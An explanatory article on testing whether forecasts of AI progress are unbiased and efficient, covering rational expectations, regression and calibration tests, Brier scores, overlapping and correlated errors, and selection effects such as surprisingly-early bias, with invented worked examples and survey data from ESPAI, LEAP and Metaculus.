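# Are forecasts of AI progress unbiased and efficient?

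## What does it mean for a forecast of AI progress to be unbiased and efficient?

Forecasts of AI progress predict such things as the score a model will reach on a mathematics test next year, the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, and the year in which machines will do any desk job better than a person. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these forecasts, so systematic errors in them can lead to bad plans. Economists have long tested forecasts of inflation and output for such errors. They call a forecast unbiased if its errors average zero, and efficient if nothing known when it was made could have predicted its error. Both ideas go back to the theory of rational expectations.

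### Rational expectations

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, wanted to explain how firms and farmers predict prices. A farmer has to decide how much to plant months before the crop sells. In older models, farmers followed a mechanical rule, such as expecting last season's price again, and made the same mistake every cycle. Muth proposed that expectations "are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He argued that if an economist's model predicted prices better than firms did, somebody could profit from the gap by storing the crop, running a firm or selling forecasts, until the firms' average expectation matched the model's prediction.

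In symbols, let *y* be the outcome and *I* the information available when the forecaster speaks. The rational forecast is

*f* = E[*y* | *I*],

the average of all the values *y* might take, each weighted by how likely it is given *I*.

Muth allowed that individual firms could be wrong and could make different predictions. Their mistakes mostly cancel out in the average, provided that the mistakes of different firms are not strongly correlated. That condition may not hold for AI, where the experts read the same papers and watch the same product launches, and could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

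A second reason for doubt is that human-level AI arrives only once, so forecasters can't practise predicting it. Thomas Sargent, one of the economists who developed the theory, explains in an entry for the online library Econlib that people who forecast the same price repeatedly tend to adjust their methods until they have removed the avoidable errors. This is plausible for wheat prices, but there is less reason than usual to assume that AI forecasts are rational, so we should test whether they are.

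### Errors, bias and efficiency

The forecast error is the difference between the outcome and the forecast, signed so that a positive error means AI progressed faster than forecast. For test scores, it is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects a score of 60 and the best model gets 75, the error is +15. For dates, it is the forecast minus the outcome. If a forecaster expects a milestone in 2030 and it arrives in 2027, the error is +3 years.

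Forecasts are biased when their average error differs from zero, and the bias can be specific to one subject. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983), which tested American economic forecasts from 1968 onwards, reports that forecasters strongly tended to underestimate inflation, while their forecasts of several other variables looked much better. Forecasts of AI progress could similarly have one bias for test scores and another for economic effects.

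Efficiency requires more than an average error of zero. It comes in two strengths, and a forecaster is weakly efficient if their past errors do not predict new ones. Someone whose forecasts were ten points too low for three years running, and are again in the fourth, fails this test. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) instead requires that past forecasts not predict errors, and *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement* (Clements, 2022) requires that the forecast itself not predict them. All of these tests use only information that the forecaster certainly had.

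Only errors that were visible when a forecast was made count against its efficiency. Suppose someone makes a two-year forecast in January 2024 and another in January 2025. Both cover 2025, so a surprise that year pushes both errors the same way, but the forecaster could not have seen the first error before making the second forecast. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, treat such correlation as normal even for the best possible long-range forecasts.

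A forecast is strongly efficient if no available information predicts its error. Diebold and Lopez call this full optimality and point out that nobody can test it in practice. Researchers can only test one set of information after another, so a forecast that has passed every test so far may still be inefficient. Fama (1970) applied the same idea to the stock market, where an efficient price "fully reflects" the available information.

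### A good forecast that misses, and an unbiased one that wastes information

Suppose a benchmark scores AI models out of 100 on a fixed set of problems, and everyone knows there is a 10% chance that a laboratory will finish a powerful new model this year. The top score in December will be 90 if it does and 40 if it doesn't. The rational forecast of that score is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.

In nine years out of ten the score is 40, so this forecast of 45 is 5 points too high, an error of −5. In the tenth year the score is 90 and the error is +45. The average error is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0, and the forecasters had no way of doing better, so one huge miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. The forecast also stays at 45 every year while the score moves between 40 and 90. A rational forecast varies less than the thing it predicts, and Muth used a similar point to explain why business surveys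 seem to understate change.

Many AI surveys ask for a median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. In the same example, the median is 40. A forecaster who gives it every time is exactly right nine times and 50 points too low once, for an average error of +5. These forecasts are biased by the definition above, even though the forecaster answered the question correctly. When scores vary smoothly, the fair check on medians is whether outcomes land above them about as often as below.

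Suppose instead that the top score rises 30 points in any year when a large new data centre opens and 10 points in any other year. Half of all years have an opening, in no particular order, and the company announces each one in January. A forecaster who ignores the announcements and always predicts a 20-point gain makes errors of +10 and −10 that average zero, and last year's error doesn't help predict this year's. The forecaster is therefore unbiased and weakly efficient, but makes an avoidable 10-point error every year, because anyone who read the announcements could have predicted its direction.

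If the forecaster had no access to the announcement, the 20-point forecast was the best one available. Clements makes this point with a series that depends on its last two values. A forecaster who sees only the latest value but makes the best use of it is efficient given what they know. So two experts with different information can disagree and both be efficient, and whether a forecast is inefficient depends on what information counts as available.

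Clements cautions that a predictable error shows irrationality only if the forecaster minded being too high as much as being too low and had no other motive, such as staying close to the crowd. An AI researcher who thinks being caught unprepared is far worse than raising a false alarm might sensibly name an early date.

### Surveys, tournaments and markets

How much people care about accuracy depends partly on how they are rewarded for it. Most of the evidence about AI comes from three kinds of source.

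If surveys pay people at all, they usually pay them for taking part rather than for accuracy. The best-known survey of AI forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round drew 2,778 researchers, a response rate of about 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Participants could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, and their reward did not depend on being right. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, worry that people who are not rewarded for accuracy may use a survey to express what they would like to happen.

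Tournament organisers score forecasts against outcomes and reward the most accurate forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts debate superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two groups were still far apart on the risks of AI after months of structured argument. Metaculus, a public website, also scores its users, but it runs continuously and pools their forecasts into a community prediction that is updated over time.

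The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, combines features of a survey and a tournament. It polls experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month and ties their pay to accuracy.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders profit by being right when the price is wrong, so no organiser has to score their forecasts. In theory, their trades bring all available information into the price, much as speculators' trades did for crops in Muth's model. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bet on a distant event ties up money for years, and that someone with a stake in an AI company may gain more from moving the price than from being right about it.

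### Four kinds of target

Whether anyone can test a forecast today depends on what it predicts. The LEAP surveys contain examples of all four kinds of forecast, and the ones used here come from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Two of the examples use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a software task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a given success rate.

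| Target | Question | Experts' answer | When the error becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score on a fixed date | Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median) | When the year ends |
| The probability of an event by a date | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% (median) | When it happens, or at the end of 2040 |
| An arrival date | Year in which AI reaches a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success | 2030 (median) | When it happens |
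| A state of the world judged by a panel | Share of LEAP panelists who will say in 2030 that AI progress was "rapid" | 23% (mean) | When the panel votes |

Forecasts of scores on fixed dates are the best ones to test now. The date arrives whatever AI does, so every forecast gets an error, whether it was too high or too low, and the wait is often only a year or so. The forecast of 3.4 hours comes from a survey that opened in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the year had ended then, the error would have been −0.3 hours, but more than seven months were left and the record could only go up.

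A probability forecast can be tested once its deadline has passed, so most of the dramatic ones can't be tested yet. Forecasts of arrival dates are harder to test. ESPAI respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then had to fit a curve through them. The forecast's error can be calculated once the milestone has been reached, but before then we know only its minimum size. For example, if someone forecast 2024 and the milestone still hasn't been reached at the end of 2026, the forecast was at least two years too early.

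Forecasts of a panel's judgement cannot be checked until the panel sits, and they are easy to misread in the meantime. Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% in the table as the chance of rapid progress. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose that description, and the Institute corrected the wording after critics noticed. The two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expert should then forecast that 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the panel will say "rapid".

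Some questions combine several of these features. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This means roughly AI that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If the panel did come to agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050. No one can score these forecasts yet, so for now researchers can only check whether changes in the answers from one survey to the next look rational.

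Forecasts that seem to be about the same event can also have different targets. Metaculus needs criteria for "AGI" that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that this makes its target narrower and easier to reach, so its forecast dates will tend to be earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A gap between two medians therefore doesn't show that either is biased.

### Calibration and the Brier score

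An event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't match a probability between 0 and 1, and probability forecasts need their own measures. One is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The Millennium Prize question supplies an example. The prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and the median expert put the chance that AI solves one of them, or substantially helps to, by 2040 at 60%. A yes counts as 1, so it gives that forecast a score of

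(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

A no gives it 0.6² = 0.36. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. With a yes, the most sceptical quarter of the experts, who gave less than 30%, score worse than 0.49, while the most confident quarter, at above 81%, score better than 0.04. (A yes can come at any time and a no only at the end of 2040, so an average over questions like this one would need some care.)

The score is useful for paying people because it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the score they should expect is

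*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and LEAP pays its panelists according to rules of this type.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without using all the available information. If 30% of the questions on a long list turn out yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster can pick out the half of the list that contains all the yeses, and answers 60% for those questions and 0% for the rest. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.12. The first forecaster scores worse because they did not use the information that separates the two halves, which is the same fault as ignoring the data-centre announcements.

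Measuring calibration also takes many questions. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance, the share that happens can land as much as 20 points away from 70% by luck. With 84 events the range is still about 10 points either way, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether events forecast at 70% have a 70% chance or a 60% chance. And AI questions are rarely independent. One strong new model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in the same direction in the same week, so 84 AI questions may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

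## How do the statistical tests work?

All the standard tests compare a list of forecasts with the outcomes that followed. In an invented example, a forecaster predicted what the top AI score, out of 100, would be on each of six benchmarks at the end of the year. Three of the benchmarks were less than a year old at the time of the forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error | New benchmark? |
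|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | +15 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 40 | +10 | Yes |
| C | 40 | 50 | +10 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 55 | +5 | No |
| E | 60 | 65 | +5 | No |
| F | 70 | 70 | 0 | No |

### The average error

The errors average 7.5 points, so AI did better than this forecaster expected. Six errors could average 7.5 by luck, though, even if the forecaster has no lasting tendency to guess low. A t-test compares the average error with its standard error, which is roughly how far such an average strays from the truth by chance. These errors have a standard deviation of 5.24 points, so the standard error is 5.24/√6 ≈ 2.14, and

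t = 7.5 / 2.14 ≈ 3.5.

An unbiased forecaster would get a t this far from zero less than 2% of the time. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis when this probability is below 5%, which with six forecasts takes a t of about 2.6. By that standard, this forecaster is biased.

A t-test on the average misses mistakes that cancel out, like those of the forecaster who ignored the data-centre announcements.

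### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test that catches some of these mistakes. The researcher plots each outcome against its forecast and fits the straight line that passes closest to the points:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast.

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, then *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Researchers test both at once, because forecasts that are always 7.5 points too low also give *b* = 1.

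In the invented data, *b* is about 0.73 and *a* is about 19.7. With this slope, when the forecaster puts one benchmark 10 points above another, the outcomes differ by only 7.3 points on average. The forecasts are too spread out, which can happen when a forecaster reacts to rumours that turn out to mean nothing. A slope above 1 would mean that the forecasts are too close together and the real differences are larger than predicted.

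The forecaster's bias is the gap between the line and the forecast at the average forecast of 45, which is 19.7 − 0.27 × 45 ≈ 7.5 points, the same average error as before. The intercept of 19.7 is only the score to expect when the forecast is zero, and none of the forecasts was near zero. At a forecast of 20 the line predicts an outcome of 34, and at a forecast of 70 it predicts 71, so the forecaster is far too low on the hard benchmarks and about right on the easy ones. The test strongly rejects the joint hypothesis that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, because a result this extreme would occur only about 0.03% of the time if that hypothesis were true.

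Forecasts can fail this test without being biased. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, studied 26 forecasts that the bank made four quarters ahead. They found a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of 1.56, and clearly rejected the joint hypothesis that *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. But the average error was only 0.13 percentage points, well within the range of chance, because inflation tended to come in above the bank's low forecasts and below its high ones, and these errors largely cancelled out. So *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 is sufficient for a forecast to be unbiased, but not necessary. This failure is better described as inefficiency, since the bank's errors could have been predicted from its own forecasts.

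### Testing errors against known information

Subtracting the forecast from both sides of the Mincer-Zarnowitz equation gives

error = *a* + (*b* − 1) × forecast.

This is a regression of the errors on something the forecaster knew, and for a rational forecaster both coefficients are zero. An orthogonality test does the same with any other known variable:

error = *c* + *d* × known variable.

For the invented forecasts, the variable is 1 for a new benchmark and 0 for an older one. Then *c* is 3.3, the average error on the older benchmarks, and *d* is 8.3, the additional error on the new ones. The t-statistic for *d* is about 3.5, and a value that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The forecaster knew how old each benchmark was, and could have done better by raising the forecasts for the new ones. But the new benchmarks also had the lowest forecasts, so these six cases can't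 show whether the larger errors come from the benchmarks being new or from the forecasts being low.

Seong and Lee used a test of this kind to find a bias that the average error didn't show. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts three quarters ahead had an average error of −0.30 points, which could easily be due to chance. They then split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the bank's target when each forecast was made. The forecasts were too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. The bank seems to have expected inflation to return to its target faster than it did.

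Since only information available at the time counts, Seong and Lee avoided using recessions, which Korean statisticians date only afterwards.

The choice of variables can also change a test's result. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested 108 professional forecasters of American output growth against seven sets of known variables. Between 19 and 56 of them failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. A researcher who tries twenty irrelevant variables should expect one to look significant by chance. A result is therefore more trustworthy if the researcher chose the variable before seeing the errors.

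### Yes/no questions

With yes/no questions, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the forecast is a probability. A straight line fits such data badly because it can run below 0 or above 1. Researchers use log odds instead, which have no upper or lower limit. The log odds of a probability *p* are

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. The calibration regression is then

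logit(true probability) = *a* + *b* × logit(stated probability),

and a well-calibrated forecaster again has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

A slope *b* above 1 means the forecaster is underconfident, with stated probabilities too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means the forecaster is overconfident. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimated these slopes from 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they closed, the slope was 1.83. Going by the slope alone, a price of 70 cents on those contracts implied a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope was 0.69, so a price of 70 cents implied about 64%.

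The intercept moves every probability in the same direction. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, events that the forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 41% of the time. When every question has the form "Will AI do this by that date?", a positive intercept means that AI progressed faster than forecast. But a yes to a question like "Will this record still stand?" means slow progress, so the researcher has to flip such questions first.

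With few questions, the estimates are very imprecise. In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of Metaculus forecasts about AI. For 23 yes/no questions from an early round, the slope was about 2.1, which means that events given a 70% chance would happen about 85% of the time. But the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 6.9, so the forecasters may have been anything from almost perfectly calibrated to severely underconfident.

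### Full distributions

Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution, for example a 10% chance that the score ends up below 30, a 50% chance that it ends up below 45, and so on. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) is the classic economics paper on testing such forecasts. The researcher finds each outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. An outcome with 90% of the forecaster's probability below it gets a value of 0.9.

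If the forecaster's distributions are right, the outcomes' percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of outcomes fall in the bottom tenth of the forecaster's distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. Too many high percentiles mean the forecasts were too low. If the outcomes pile up at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, and if they pile up in the middle, too wide.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how unevenly the outcomes are spread across the percentiles. For every percentile, it compares the share of outcomes that fell below it with the share that should have, and takes the largest gap. Suppose the invented forecaster had put a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points around each forecast. The outcomes for benchmarks A to F would then fall at percentiles 93, 84, 84, 69, 69 and 50. Only one of the six outcomes (17%) falls below the 69th percentile, where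 69% should, so the largest gap is about 52.5 points. With six forecasts, a gap of about 52 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, so these distributions only just fail.

With more forecasts, the test can detect smaller gaps, but it is still not very sensitive. Open Philanthropy ran it on 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament about AI, after flipping questions where a lower number meant faster progress. With 69 questions, the gap has to exceed roughly 16 points, and the test found no evidence of bias. But when Open Philanthropy separated the questions by type, it found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Outcomes below the forecast median were also more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although the second range should hold four times as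 many.

As with calibration, a forecaster can pass this test while ignoring all the news, for example by giving the same broad historical distribution every year.

If a forecaster gives only one percentile, such as the 90th, researchers can run a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on that percentile. They fit a line that has 90% of the outcomes below it and again check for *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) gives a finance example in which a standard model forecasts the loss that markets should exceed only 1% of the time. The slopes were below 1, and the model predicted too little risk in calm markets and too much in volatile ones.

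### Overlapping forecasts

The calculations so far treat the errors as independent, but they are not when forecast periods overlap. Suppose the six forecasts each predict the same benchmark two years ahead and were made in consecutive Januaries. If the surprises in different years are independent and have the same variance, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they share one of their two years.

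Six such errors contain less information than six independent ones. The variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + 2 × (5/6) × 0.5 ≈ 1.83, so its standard error is larger by √1.83 ≈ 1.35. That brings the t-statistic down from 3.5 to 2.6, right at the threshold for rejection. (Even 2.6 is generous, because errors with surprises in common also tend to look less scattered than they really are.)

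The usual remedy is the Newey-West standard error, which Seong and Lee use. It adds an estimate of how strongly errors close together in time are related, giving less weight to pairs further apart. This changes the confidence in the average error and the slope, but not their values. However, six errors would be too few to estimate the correction well.

Repeated surveys have more overlap than this. Dovern and Weisser (2008), in *Are They Really Rational?*, studied a monthly survey in which each panelist forecast the same year's growth or inflation up to 24 times. An unexpected event in March affected the errors in every panelist's January and February forecasts for that year. Forecasts made in the same month for this year and the next also missed some of the same events. Dovern and Weisser accounted for all of this overlap in their standard errors. Tests of repeated AI surveys need to do the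 same, and also account for benchmark scores that jump together when a strong model comes out.

### Groups and individuals

Most published AI forecasts are averages or medians of a group, and a group's average can fail a test that every member would pass. Suppose a benchmark score starts from 50. It gains 10 points if laboratories buy a lot of computing power and loses 10 if they don't, and it gains or loses another 10 depending on whether a new training method works. One expert knows only whether laboratories will buy the computing power, and a second knows only whether the method will work. Each forecasts 60 after good news and 40 after bad news.

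Both experts are rational, but each piece of news reaches only one of them. When the first expert says 60, the score is 70 half the time and 50 the other half, which averages 60, so the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope for that expert's forecasts is 1. When both experts have good news, their average forecast is 60 and the score is 70. When both have bad news, their average forecast is 40 and the score is 30. The slope for the average forecast is therefore 2, because averaging halves the effect of each piece of news.

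Averaging rational forecasts can raise the slope above 1 but cannot lower it below 1, because the average never varies more than its members do. If the six forecasts in the table were group averages, a slope of 0.73 would therefore suggest that at least some members were inefficient. In Dovern and Weisser's data, group averages often failed tests of rationality even where the individuals were rational.

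Averaging forecasts can also hide individual biases. If one expert always forecasts 10 points too high and another always forecasts 10 points too low, their average is unbiased.

Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, avoided both problems by testing professional forecasters individually. They also used standard errors that allowed for forecasters making the same mistake, and compared the forecasts with the first published price data instead of later revisions. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs did not reject rationality. The forecasters had an economic incentive to be accurate, which most people who answer AI surveys don't have.

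*To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither* (Bonham and Cohen, 2001) shows that testing individuals by pooling everyone's forecasts into one large sample can give wrong answers even if every forecaster is rational, because the forecasts share the same outcomes. When 2,778 researchers forecast the same milestone, as they did in the 2023 ESPAI survey, there is only one outcome to compare their forecasts with.

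### When a biased report is rational

Clements's caution about forecasters who mind one kind of error more than the other applies to all these tests. Suppose a score will be either 40 or 60, with equal probability. The unbiased forecast is 50. But suppose a planner at a safety agency considers a forecast that is too low three times as harmful as one that is too high by the same amount, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The planner's best forecast is then 55, because 3 × (60 − 55) = 1 × (55 − 40). The errors (score minus forecast) are +5 or −15, which average −5. Given enough such forecasts, a t-test would show that the planner is biased, although the planner has used all the information correctly.

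Elliott and colleagues describe these costs with one number, α. Squared positive errors get a weight of α and squared negative errors get a weight of 1 − α, so α is 0.5 for someone who minds both equally and 0.75 for the planner. When forecasts are rational, α is also the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high, which for the planner is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Researchers can therefore work backwards from a forecaster's errors to the costs that would justify them.

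Of the 108 forecasters of output growth, 90 had guessed too low on average. When Elliott and colleagues assumed that guessing too high was as bad as guessing too low by the same amount, close to 30% of the forecasters failed the test at the 5% level. That share fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce, when they allowed each forecaster a different α. Most of the α values were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, a forecast that is too high is one and a half times as bad as one that is equally far too low, which is not an extreme preference. In a much smaller sample that recorded where people worked, academics had values closer to 0.5 than forecasters in industry and banking.

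Weighting high and low errors differently can't justify every set of forecasts. The invented forecaster's predictions were never too high, so the implied α is 0, and no finite difference in weights would justify them. The same α also has to explain the errors in every situation. If a forecaster's errors imply 0.3 on new benchmarks and 0.7 on old ones, no single fixed weighting can explain them. But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test often fails to detect real inefficiency with the short records most forecasters have.

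An orthogonality test can also give misleading results when a forecaster minds errors in one direction more than the other. A forecaster who is more worried about being too high will lower their forecasts more when they are less certain. If new benchmarks are harder to predict, results on them will exceed the forecasts by more on average, and a benchmark's age will seem to predict the errors even though the forecaster took it into account. Elliott and colleagues recommend checking whether the variable being tested also predicts the absolute size of the errors.

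A report can also look biased because it is a median, as in the earlier example of the powerful new model, or a most likely value. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) presents tests for each kind of answer. The test for a median uses only the sign of each error, so a miss of 50 points counts as much as a miss of 1. The most likely value is harder to test. The method for it compares misses on either side of the forecast and gives little weight to distant ones.

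Researchers applied these tests to nearly 4,000 answers from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, which asked people what they expected to earn in four months. The answers failed when treated as forecasts of the average or the median, but passed when treated as forecasts of the most likely value. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of American output passed as forecasts of the average. AI researchers asked what score they "expect" could also give either an average or a most likely value.

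If the six invented forecasts were medians, the evidence of bias would be weaker. One outcome matched its forecast exactly and the other five were all higher. Five fair coins all land on the same side about 6% of the time, so the median test would not reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 5% level.

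## Why can good forecasts of AI look biased?

All of these tests assume a fair sample of forecasts and outcomes, which researchers often don't have for AI. Some outcomes become known years before others, one strong model can settle many questions at once, and benchmark designers look for problems that AI can't yet solve. Any of these can make a good forecaster look biased, and some can also hide real bias.

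### Milestones that arrive early

Suppose a perfect forecaster considers 100 independent AI milestones. Each has about a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The forecaster knows this and gives every milestone a median of 20 years.

The chance that a milestone arrives within four years is

1 − 0.5^(4/20) ≈ 0.13,

so after four years about 13 of them have arrived. A researcher who looks up those 13 finds that every one came at least 16 years before its median, and about 18 years before it on average. The forecaster seems to have badly underestimated AI every time. But the other 87 milestones are missing from the researcher's data, because they don't have an arrival date yet. About 37 of them will arrive before the 20 years are up and 50 will arrive later, so in the end the medians will prove exactly right.

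Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names this illusion. It affects forecasts of events that can happen at any time, such as technological milestones, but not events with a fixed date, such as elections. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events, each with a random deadline and its own bell curve for when it would happen. The simulated forecaster knew every curve and gave the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then measured the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced times, using only the events whose outcomes were known by then. The forecasts looked too low until the last of these times, when every deadline had passed and the calibration was almost perfect.

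Real forecasts have the same problem. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes there reached 7.1. Anyone who grades only the earthquakes that have happened will conclude that the Survey underestimated the risk, but the forecasts for areas that haven't had one can't be graded until 2038.

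Lehmann also analyzed all 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on the 2,018 yes/no questions settled by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date, among them whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these 35 raised the share of events that happened by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. That shift is small, but the 35 questions were only 1.7% of the total, and it could be much larger for AI, where many questions have distant deadlines. Suppose forecasters gave a 30% chance to each of 60 events whose deadlines have passed, and 18 happened, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If a researcher adds ten events that were also given a 30% chance and have already happened before their later deadlines, the count becomes 28 out of 70, or 40%.

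The illusion can also hide a real bias. If forecasters expect AI milestones too soon, they may still look well calibrated, because the milestones reached early are scored first and partly offset their error. Lehmann distinguishes this illusion from a bias in the forecasts themselves. Because organisers can score an event as soon as it happens, forecasters who want a good score sooner may exaggerate the chance that it happens soon.

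The simplest remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed. A question due in 2025 that came true in 2023 counts, but one due in 2035 that came true in 2025 is left out until its deadline. Metaculus makes this kind of adjustment in its public track record. The drawback is that researchers must set aside some of the most interesting results, including the mathematics milestones that AI has reached well before their deadlines.

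The better remedy is to ask for a full distribution over dates, which researchers can score at any time. The perfect forecaster's distribution gives each milestone a 13% chance of arriving within four years, so after four years about 13 out of 100 should have arrived, and about 13 have. Luck would usually put the number between 7 and 20, so 30 arrivals would be evidence that the forecasts were too slow.

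If the forecaster gave only a median, the researcher has to guess the rest of the distribution, and that guess can affect whether the forecast looks biased. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival. But if the forecaster had in mind a bell curve centred on 20 years with a standard deviation of 8, each milestone had only a 2% chance of arriving within four years, and 13 arrivals in that time would be a serious forecasting failure. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence requires less guesswork, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a spread of years as well as the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert gives a 25% chance that this agreement comes by 2039, assuming it comes before 2100. Combined with the 80% chance of agreement before 2100, that implies roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039,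 which researchers can check decades before 2100.

### How many independent questions are there?

Good forecasts can look biased even after all their deadlines have passed if the same surprise affected all the outcomes. Suppose 20 forecasts predict the scores on 20 benchmarks at the end of the same year. Half the variance of each error comes from something that affects every benchmark equally, such as an unexpectedly good training method, and the other half is specific to that benchmark, so any two errors have a correlation of 0.5.

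If *n* errors each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The average is therefore only as precise as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent errors. Statisticians call this the effective sample size, and for the 20 benchmarks it is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. Adding more benchmarks barely helps. With 84 of them it is 1.98, and it can never go above 1/ρ, which here is 2. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the 20 benchmarks are worth only about four independent ones.

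A single surprise can push all of a year's forecast errors in the same direction, and ignoring this can make weak evidence of bias look strong. Suppose 20 errors average 7.5 points and each has a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the t-statistic is about 3.4. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.0, and the average error could easily be luck. The researcher can't detect the common surprise by looking at how much the 20 errors differ from each other, because it moves them all by the same amount. Only forecasts from several different years can show how large such surprises usually are.

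There is some evidence that one belief influences many of a forecaster's answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think HLMI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. But where the two expectations are linked, a forecaster who is wrong about the general pace of AI will be wrong on many questions in the same direction.

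### How benchmarks enter and leave the sample

Benchmark designers often keep only the problems that current models get wrong. Suppose they start with 1,000 problems, and the best model has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. They run it once, throw out the 500 or so problems it solved and publish the rest. The model's starting score is 0%, but if somebody runs the same model again, it will get about 50%. A forecaster who knows only the starting score and predicts 20% for next year will be about 30 points too low even if AI makes no progress.

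Less extreme selection has a smaller effect, but it still makes new benchmarks unrepresentative. Questions for forecasters often use the hardest material available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. If such forecasts turn out too low, that is evidence about forecasts for hard new benchmarks, and forecasts for older or easier ones may have been accurate.

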